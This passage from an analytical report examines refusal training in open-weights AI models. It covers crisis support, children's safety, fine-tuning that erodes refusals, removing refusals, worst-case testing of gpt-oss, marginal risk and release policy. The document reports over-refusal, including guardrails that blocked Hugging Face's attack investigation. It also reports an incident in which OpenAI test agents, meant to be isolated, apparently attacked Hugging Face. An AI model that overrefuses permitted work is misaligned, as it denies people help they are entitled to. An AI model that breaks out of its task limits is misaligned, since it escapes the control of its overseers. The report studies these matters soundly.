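*UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that work with both text and images, and none of the open ones refused or blocked unsafe requests. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 avoided harmful output mostly by refusing. If developers of text models also stopped training them to refuse, a person with a harmful request would not need to look for a copy with its refusals removed, because the original would comply.

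### People in distress

A model has to distinguish a message from someone who says they want to die, which may not ask for anything dangerous, from a request for a method of self-harm. Unedited models usually refuse requests for a method. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that the models in its sample, which included open-weights models, declined about 91% of requests about suicide and self-harm.

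Some models also turn away people who only disclose how they feel. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models more than 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on their source, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to engage with 10% to 19%. These figures include both flat refusals and answers that only referred the person elsewhere. Most of the other models nearly always engaged.

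The researchers also checked every answer for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief. On posts from a Reddit support forum, 17.8% to 63.9% of answers had at least one fault, depending on the model, so models that engaged could still respond badly.

Goel and colleagues tried several ways to improve the models' answers. The models engaged more when told that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, and suppressing the refusal direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama had the same effect. But neither change reliably reduced the faults in the answers, and either could increase them. A response protocol written with clinicians consistently reduced both refusals and faults. An automatic judge scored the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

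The refusal direction in this experiment came from ordinary harmful requests, excluding those about suicide and self-harm, but it still contributed to refusals of people in distress. Training a model to refuse criminals can apparently also make it refuse some people who need help. Removing the refusals does not teach the model how to respond to these people.

A model can also withdraw from a user without refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and Vaz (2025) assessed the open model OLMo-2-32b with the help of 43 therapists and trainees. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, contrary to good clinical practice. This result covers only one model, but the problem would not have shown up in a count of refusals.

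*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of support more directly. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, listed what a good answer to each should do, and weighted each item. A model's score is the weight of the items it satisfied divided by the total weight. Suppose a clinician gives 20 points for asking about immediate danger, 10 for naming a crisis service and 10 for warmth. A warm answer that asks about danger but names no service scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

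The 25 models had a median score of 71.4%, while the clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%. Meta's open-weights Muse Glimmer 30B scored 80.6%, while its older Llama 4 Maverick, also open-weights, scored 41.2%, the lowest of all. Maverick met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising that the user was in crisis. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, and scores depended partly on reply length, but the 39-point gap means that a person in crisis gets very different treatment depending on which model a firm installed.

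Most models were good at avoiding harm but much worse at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless answers but only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards getting the person help.

Refusal training is only partly responsible for these results. It affects whether a model refuses to help someone, but the quality of the support also depends on the rest of post-training and on any instructions the firm adds.

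### Children and the wording of refusals

A general-purpose model usually doesn't know how old its user is, so children often get the same default behaviour as adults. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven models on prompts about risks to children. The open-weights Kimi K2 gave unacceptable answers to more than 30% of them, about the same as the hosted models Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hosted models had both the lowest rate, 2.3% for Claude Fable 5, and the highest, 58% for GPT-5.4, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee a good default.

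A model that is strict on one subject isn't necessarily strict on another either. Kimi K2.6, a later model from the same developer, had the highest refusal rate in the biology test described earlier.

All seven models in *CAREBench* failed the same three prompts. One disguised grooming as a request to translate teenage slang, and refusing might have been right. The other two concerned grief after a chatbot changed and an emotional attachment that discouraged the user from seeking outside help. Refusing to talk would not obviously help a child in either situation.

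How a model refuses may matter as much as whether it does. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) argues that a child who gets a vague refusal may keep asking, while a clear warning and a suggestion to talk to an adult may end the attempt. It therefore rates responses on a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, instead of counting every refusal as equally good. The argument is a plausible hypothesis about children's behaviour, not a measurement. Adults may react differently to the same wording, since people rarely preferred an answer that refused on ethical grounds in the votes Kireyev cites. A developer that releases one set of weights must choose one default for both groups, although a firm that knows its users are children can add its own instructions.

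### Limits on agents

When a chatbot complies with a harmful request, a person still has to act on the answer. An agent may delete files or send messages itself, so it may need to refuse partway through a task that looked harmless at the start. Refusal training can affect whether it stops, and so can the permissions its owner gives it. A firm that denies an agent access to its payment system doesn't have to rely on the model to refuse a fraudulent transfer.

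An agent can also overstep its limits when no user has asked it for anything harmful. In an August 2026 incident report, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face the previous month. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had not released these agents' weights, so the case is not evidence about open-weights models, but it shows why refusing harmful requests and staying within a task's limits are different problems.

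There is little direct evidence on how well unedited open-weights models keep to such limits. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, which covered part of the question, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

### How well the default lasts

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. The problem has persisted in newer models.

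In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on general question-and-answer examples with no harmful content. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
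|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Some of these models were so damaged that a competent firm would probably notice and start again. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge exam from 68.6% to 55.0%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 lowered it to 28.0%, not far above guessing. The Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because it still scored 65.3% and would look fine in an ordinary check of its abilities, yet it gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the harmful requests.

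More refusal training beforehand gave only limited protection. Guo and colleagues trained versions of both models on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced unsafe answers to zero. After 100 harmless examples and ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was back up to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen.

However, the loss was easy to reverse. Ten examples of refusals brought unsafe answers back to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. Inside the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusing was still present, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the safer model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This fits the earlier evidence that harmful fine-tuning changes how a model responds to a request more than whether it detects harm.

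#### Models that people actually share

Laboratory fine-tuning may be harsher than what people do in practice. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested twelve small models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight were Llama models and four were Qwen models, each with between 1 and 2 billion weights. The tests measured harmful compliance, help with computer attacks, over-refusal and general ability.

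The eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 percentage points lower on safety than Meta's original chat model. One of them was the base model from before Meta's chat training, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points. The Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher on safety than their original, but their rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests was 20.1 points higher. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more or less likely to refuse by default, and a firm may end up with one that refuses too much.

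Individual models differed more than the averages suggest. Three were trained to call other software, which agents need to do. Safety fell by 1.1 and 5.7 points in the two Llama models and rose by 18.5 points in the Qwen model, but the Qwen model's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests also rose by 29.7 points. Han and Takahashi chose models with good documentation and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe, so the averages don't describe a typical downloaded model.

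They also tried to repair the models with a small, removable change to the weights that strengthens a direction like the one abliteration suppresses. In the Llama models, safety rose by an average of 8.5 points, more than it had fallen during fine-tuning. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a sharper trade-off against over-refusal and general ability. A user who has the weights can remove the change.

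*SafeTune* (2026) provides tools for firms that fine-tune models, since they are best placed to check what they have changed. Its test models also refused less after training on data that was not intentionally harmful. It is unclear whether repairs made with these tools last through further fine-tuning.

A small edit can remove a model's default behaviour, and apparently a small repair can restore it. Whether a product's users get the refusals the developer trained therefore depends a good deal on whether the firm adapting the model tests for them afterwards.

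### Refusals that get in the way of legitimate work

Even with a low rate of over-refusal, a model can refuse more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others, it turns away 90 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of its refusals are mistakes. That might be acceptable if the harmful requests concern weapons and the mistakes only delay someone by a minute, but some mistakes have more serious consequences.

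Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff investigating the July 2026 attack used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, whose guardrails blocked requests containing real attack commands and malicious code. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on the company's own machines. This let them finish in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

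In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI, used the case to argue that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that limits on American models only made the country less competitive. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, used it to argue that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models.

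The case is good evidence that guardrails can block urgent, legitimate work, but weaker evidence for removing refusals from open-weights models. Hugging Face does not say that anyone had edited GLM-5.2, so the default may already have been permissive enough. The company also does not say whether the hosted models refused or an external filter stopped the requests. It says the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

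Hosted services can also check who is asking. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models with the strongest hacking abilities to people in special access programmes. A downloaded model can't verify that its user is an investigator. Unless investigators and attackers phrase their requests differently, its developer has to train it either to refuse both or to help both.

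### Political refusals

Some refusals, including many that China's rules require, protect a government from criticism and have little to do with preventing harm. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, became a well-known example because it either declined to discuss subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or gave the government's view of them. The following month, an American company published a version it had retrained to answer questions on censored topics.

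Many people who want models to refuse questions about weapons would still defend removing refusals about politically censored events. A student who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 threatens no one, and a refusal withholds information that is freely available in most countries. The same reasoning could apply to any model trained to avoid a subject for political or commercial reasons.

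Removing refusals may not remove censorship. A model that no longer refuses may still repeat the official account of an event, or it may know little about the event because its training data omitted it. Correcting either problem takes further training on accurate material. Tests in English can also miss some censorship. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which audited 21 open-weights models in English only, warns that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek may behave differently in their native languages.

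An edit aimed at political refusals could also affect refusals on other topics. When Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity, refusals about misinformation fell even more on average. Someone who wants honest answers about history may get a model that is also more willing to help with fraud, unless the editor takes care to prevent it.

### The case for edited models, and the vulnerable user

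People who make edited models defend them on practical and political grounds. Their practical argument is that the models are useful for work like the court translations and authorised hacking described earlier. In the NPR story that WXXI News published, Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher who worries about such models, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

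The developer of a widely used tool for removing refusals makes a political case for it. He objects that a "very small set of entities" determines what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compares a language model to a search engine, and expects that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

The practical uses alone don't justify removing every refusal for everyone. A court that needs testimony about violence translated doesn't need a model that will also help plan an attack, so a selective edit or a model with better judgement about context would serve it just as well. People who make the political argument would still object, because a developer or an access programme would be deciding which uses are legitimate.

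The objection about vulnerable users is harder to answer by appealing to freedom of choice. Hunter worries that an edited model may cheerfully encourage an isolated person who describes a violent plan. The experiment by Goel and colleagues gives this concern some indirect support. When the researchers suppressed refusal in two small models, the models engaged more with suicidal posts but did not reliably respond more safely. The experiment used existing posts and did not measure what happened to anyone, so it can't show how often an edited model makes a crisis worse.

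Someone may also choose an edited model for franker answers about politics or a darker character in a story, then turn to it in a crisis, when they need something different from it. An adult who knowingly accepted that risk has a stronger claim to be left alone than a teenager who shares the computer.

Other people use these models without having chosen to. General chatbots were the largest group among the applications that 10a Labs found using or recommending uncensored models, and their users may not know that the model is uncensored. For those users, the editor's decisions are the default, including any changes the edit made to the model's other judgements. The editor or the firm running the chatbot could add instructions for responding to people in crisis. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, a clinicians' protocol made answers safer and reduced refusals, but those models had not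 been edited to remove refusals. Nobody seems to have tested whether the protocol would work as well in an edited model.

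## What a decision to release weights can rest on

Only the original developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, and that decision is almost impossible to reverse. Anyone who later edits the model controls how the edited copy responds to users. People will probably remove the refusals from any popular model soon after its release, so the developer has to judge what the model could do without them.

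### Testing a model without its refusals

Developers of open-weights models have often estimated possible harm by reporting the released model's refusal rate on unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer published. On one of their biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology.

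Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They trained an internal copy of the larger model to stop refusing, and it refused almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities. This supports the sceptic's second premise for a model with 117 billion weights, although few people who edit released weights have OpenAI's expertise. The researchers also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

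OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker with technical skill, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is much more capable than a hobbyist with an automated tool for removing refusals.

The researchers compared the retrained copies with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below the "High" threshold in its internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own tests, the copies scored below o3 overall, and the company cited this result among its reasons for releasing the weights.

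The argument is that the worst version of gpt-oss is below the threshold because it is less capable than o3, which is also below the threshold. This works only if the tests correctly rank models on the abilities that matter for harm, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in a real attack. The argument also relies on OpenAI's judgement of o3, so the same company set the threshold, classified o3, ran most of the tests and made the release decision.

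This argument does not rely on refusals, because the researchers had removed them. They did not need to do this for cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss had not refused any of the test tasks in that area.

### What the test can show

A worst-case test shows the worst that the testers managed to produce. Other people might match the level of ability that OpenAI's researchers reached, and the test can't rule out that someone will exceed it. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why someone might: their specialised training data was limited, their copies used fairly simple software tools, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that data filtering had removed. But they also used OpenAI's best training methods, which most attackers don't have. The result may therefore overstate what a typical attacker could do in 2025 and understate what a very capable one could do later.

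SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. On these, the retrained copies performed about as well as o3 on average. The conclusion still holds if o3 was comfortably below the threshold, but the margin looks smaller than in OpenAI's own tests. The feedback METR and others gave on the study is useful, but it doesn't replicate the results.

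OpenAI's retraining would be difficult to repeat exactly because OpenAI kept the retrained copies private and described the training only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. Anyone can now retrain the public version of gpt-oss and see how capable it becomes, but if the result were more dangerous than OpenAI's, it would be too late to withhold the weights.

Even so, the study gives much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate does. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests gives developers an incentive to rely on superficial safeguards. A developer that reports only refusal rates can improve them without making an edited copy any less dangerous.

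#### How the result ages

The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but people can probably do more with them now. They can connect the model to better search tools, or to software that divides a long task among several copies of it. They can also retrain it on data that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. Old test results therefore become less reliable as estimates of the most the model could do.

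As rival models improve, an older model adds less to what is already available. Part of the comparison in the OpenAI study was out of date before publication. The external tests did not include two strong open-weights models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

A developer could repeat its worst-case test every year. If the result got worse, the developer could warn people and be more careful with its next model, but it could not recall the weights it had already released.

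### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it

A model adds little risk by giving instructions that are already widely available, even if they look alarming. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to comparing the model with what was already available than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do little about a model once the weights are public. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weights models but did not substantially advance them.

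#### Small steps that add up

Suppose we could score models on a scale where 100 means that a novice with the model could build a dangerous weapon. The best open-weights model scores 70, and every developer follows the rule that a release may raise the best available score by no more than 4 points. If each release adds the full 4 points, the eighth scores 102, even though every developer followed the rule and could truthfully say that its model added little.

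This happens because the steps add up to the whole distance. If R₀ is the risk before the first release and Rₙ is the risk after the nth, then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

A limit on each bracket does not limit the total risk unless it also limits the number of releases. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to also consider absolute risk, which is the total risk with the model available.

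An absolute limit is hard to maintain once someone exceeds it. Suppose developers agree never to publish a model that scores above 100, and someone outside the agreement publishes one that scores 103. Withholding a model that scores 101 would now deprive people of its benefits while hardly reducing the risk, so the marginal test would allow its release even though the absolute test would forbid it. Following the marginal test would be reasonable in that one case, but if everyone expected developers to do so, the limit would last only until the least careful developer crossed it.

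Timing matters too. If two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week and each assumes that the other will publish, each can conclude that its own release adds no risk. Both then publish, although no model that dangerous would have been public if both had held back.

#### Choosing the comparison

The answer also depends on what the developer counts as already available. Wallace and colleagues compared retrained copies of gpt-oss with rival open-weights models that they had not retrained. This probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, because an attacker could improve the rivals too. The choice was cautious, but they made it partly because retraining every model would have been too much work.

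Counting hosted models as already available would understate the risk that releasing weights adds. The biology comparison between gpt-oss and o3 used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public cannot get. An attacker would have to jailbreak the ordinary version while OpenAI monitored the account, so a downloadable model with the same ability would add some risk. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how capable gpt-oss is than of how much risk its release adds.

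These tests also concern determined attackers. A full estimate of marginal risk would have to include the casual users who may stop when the released version refuses.

### How far open-weights models trail

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The November update on safeguards to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists real-time monitoring and deployment controls among these protections. These two work only while the developer runs the model, so the time open-weights models take to catch up with hosted ones roughly indicates how long an ability stays behind such protections.

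Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. The best open-weights models were 8 points behind on its index, which combines many tests of ability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap may have widened slightly, or the change may reflect ordinary variation between releases.

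The gap differs between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weights models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A general average may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in biology or hacking.

Public tests may also make open-weights models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months. But open-weights models may do worse on private tests partly because the companies hosting them for those tests configured them badly.

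The British and American institutes found a large gap in one simulated cyberattack in their test of Kimi K3, but the result doesn't convert to a number of months.

Epoch AI made its estimate before Kimi K3 appeared. In August 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). They were discussing usefulness to businesses, which is related to usefulness to an attacker but not the same.

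People can draw opposite conclusions from a gap of a few months. The gap gives governments and companies little time to prepare for an ability before anyone can download a model that has it, which is a reason to test open-weights models carefully. It also means that blocking one developer's release might delay the ability by only a few months, which makes a ban look less worthwhile.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

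The Chinese model Kimi K3 made this question a public dispute. Its performance was close to that of leading American models, which prompted technology companies to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the American government was also considering sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of technology.

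Twenty-five companies and organisations signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, which covers Anthropic's reply three days later, reports 77 signatories. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

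The signatories want American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Part of their case is economic. Open weights let a hospital or a small firm adapt a good model without training one, keep control of its data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The rest concerns safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models. Outside researchers can examine open weights and find faults that a company might miss in a closed model. And if everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or failure in one of them could affect many people.

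The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not mention refusals. Their case depends on defenders gaining at least as much as attackers, and it would be much the same if every open-weights model came without refusals. Their case is therefore compatible with the sceptic's view, but it does not support the claim that refusals are useless.

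The signatories also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but it is harder to apply to open weights, because many people may have copies by the time anyone demonstrates a serious harm.

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei agrees with much of the letter and calls open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, and this worry does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

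He disagrees with the signatories about who benefits from broad access. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's main example of defence is cybersecurity, and Hugging Face staff have used an open-weights model to investigate an attack. Broad access could favour defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, in which case neither example shows which side it favours for AI in general.

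Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weights models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denies.

Instead of a ban, he wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. A developer could then publish weights if the tests showed that the risk was acceptable. Refusals have a small role in this proposal because he has doubts about guardrails on open weights, though he allows that new training methods might make these models safer. He does not specify whether the testers would examine the model as released or a copy with its refusals removed. This matters because a dangerous model could pass many tests just by refusing to answer.

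David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects to the regulator that such testing would need. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Fortune, 2026) quotes him predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences.) Sacks adds that the United States would handicap itself, because China would not accept the same constraints. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. If China did not cooperate, American rules would delay American releases while people everywhere could still download comparable Chinese models.

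### Refusals as one layer among several

Bengio and colleagues describe both the benefits of open weights for research and access and the harms. They note that modified open-weights image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They consider the technical safeguards for open weights immature, and they don't endorse any policy on open weights.

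Refusal training can serve as one layer in defence in depth, a strategy in which several imperfect safeguards make up for each other's failures. Suppose refusals, an external filter and account monitoring each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their failures are unrelated. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can switch off the filter and has no account to monitor, so refusals alone miss 10%. If that person also removes the refusals, nothing in the model stops the requests.

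Failures are often related because a clever prompt may get past two safeguards at once, so a hosted model's combined safeguards fail more than 0.1% of the time. The example still shows why refusals can be useful as one layer of protection but a poor basis for deciding whether to release weights. With open weights, the remaining layer is society's ability to withstand misuse, for example by fixing vulnerable software quickly.

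### Releasing in stages

Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for problems before making the weights public. The developer might begin with a small group of testers and then offer the model as a hosted service. At each of these stages, it can still improve the safeguards, delay the next stage or cancel the release.

Hosting the model before releasing its weights would make refusals more useful than they are in a worst-case test. The developer could see which harmful requests the model accepts and which harmless ones it refuses, then correct the default behaviour before anyone downloads the weights. It could also observe what people do after a refusal, though they may act differently when a company can see their requests.

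The developer could also let customers fine-tune the hosted model before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to study misuse would generally not restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people would do. Some customers would presumably remove the refusals, and the developer could learn how easily they did it and what they wanted the model for while it could still shut down the altered copies. But someone planning a serious attack has good reason to wait for the weights, so a trial that revealed little misuse would not prove that a release was safe.

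Other intermediate stages are technically harder:

- In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The two parts have to exchange information for every token, which slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the hidden part.
- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. Few people have such chips, and smaller developers may be unable to afford them.
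- A developer could publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights in practice, while the larger gpt-oss has over a thousand times as many.

Staging a release also takes time. If open-weights models trail by about four months, a developer that spends three months on trials may publish a model that rivals have already matched. That lowers the marginal risk of the release, but it also lowers the commercial reward for being careful.

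### Tracking modified copies

Casper and colleagues also want better ways to track models after release. Someone who finds a harmful model online may not know which original model it came from or what its maker changed.

One method puts a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in a model. Some watermarks alter how the software picks each word, and users can turn those off. A mark in the weights is harder to remove, but one that survives editing may be easier to notice or may affect the model's output. A second method needs no advance preparation, because researchers compare the weights of different models and reconstruct a family tree, or test statistically whether two models came from separate training runs. A third uses cryptographic records that let a developer prove how it trained a model, so a firm further down the supply chain can check what it received.

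Tracking edited copies of a model could help a hosting platform recognise repackaged copies of a model it has removed, and help a developer enforce a licence that forbids removing safeguards. It could also inform the next release decision. If a developer knew how many people used edited copies of its last model, and in which products, it would have some evidence about the harm its refusals failed to prevent. Today it has download counts, which omit most of this information. Tracking can't restore a refusal, though, or show what someone does on a private computer.
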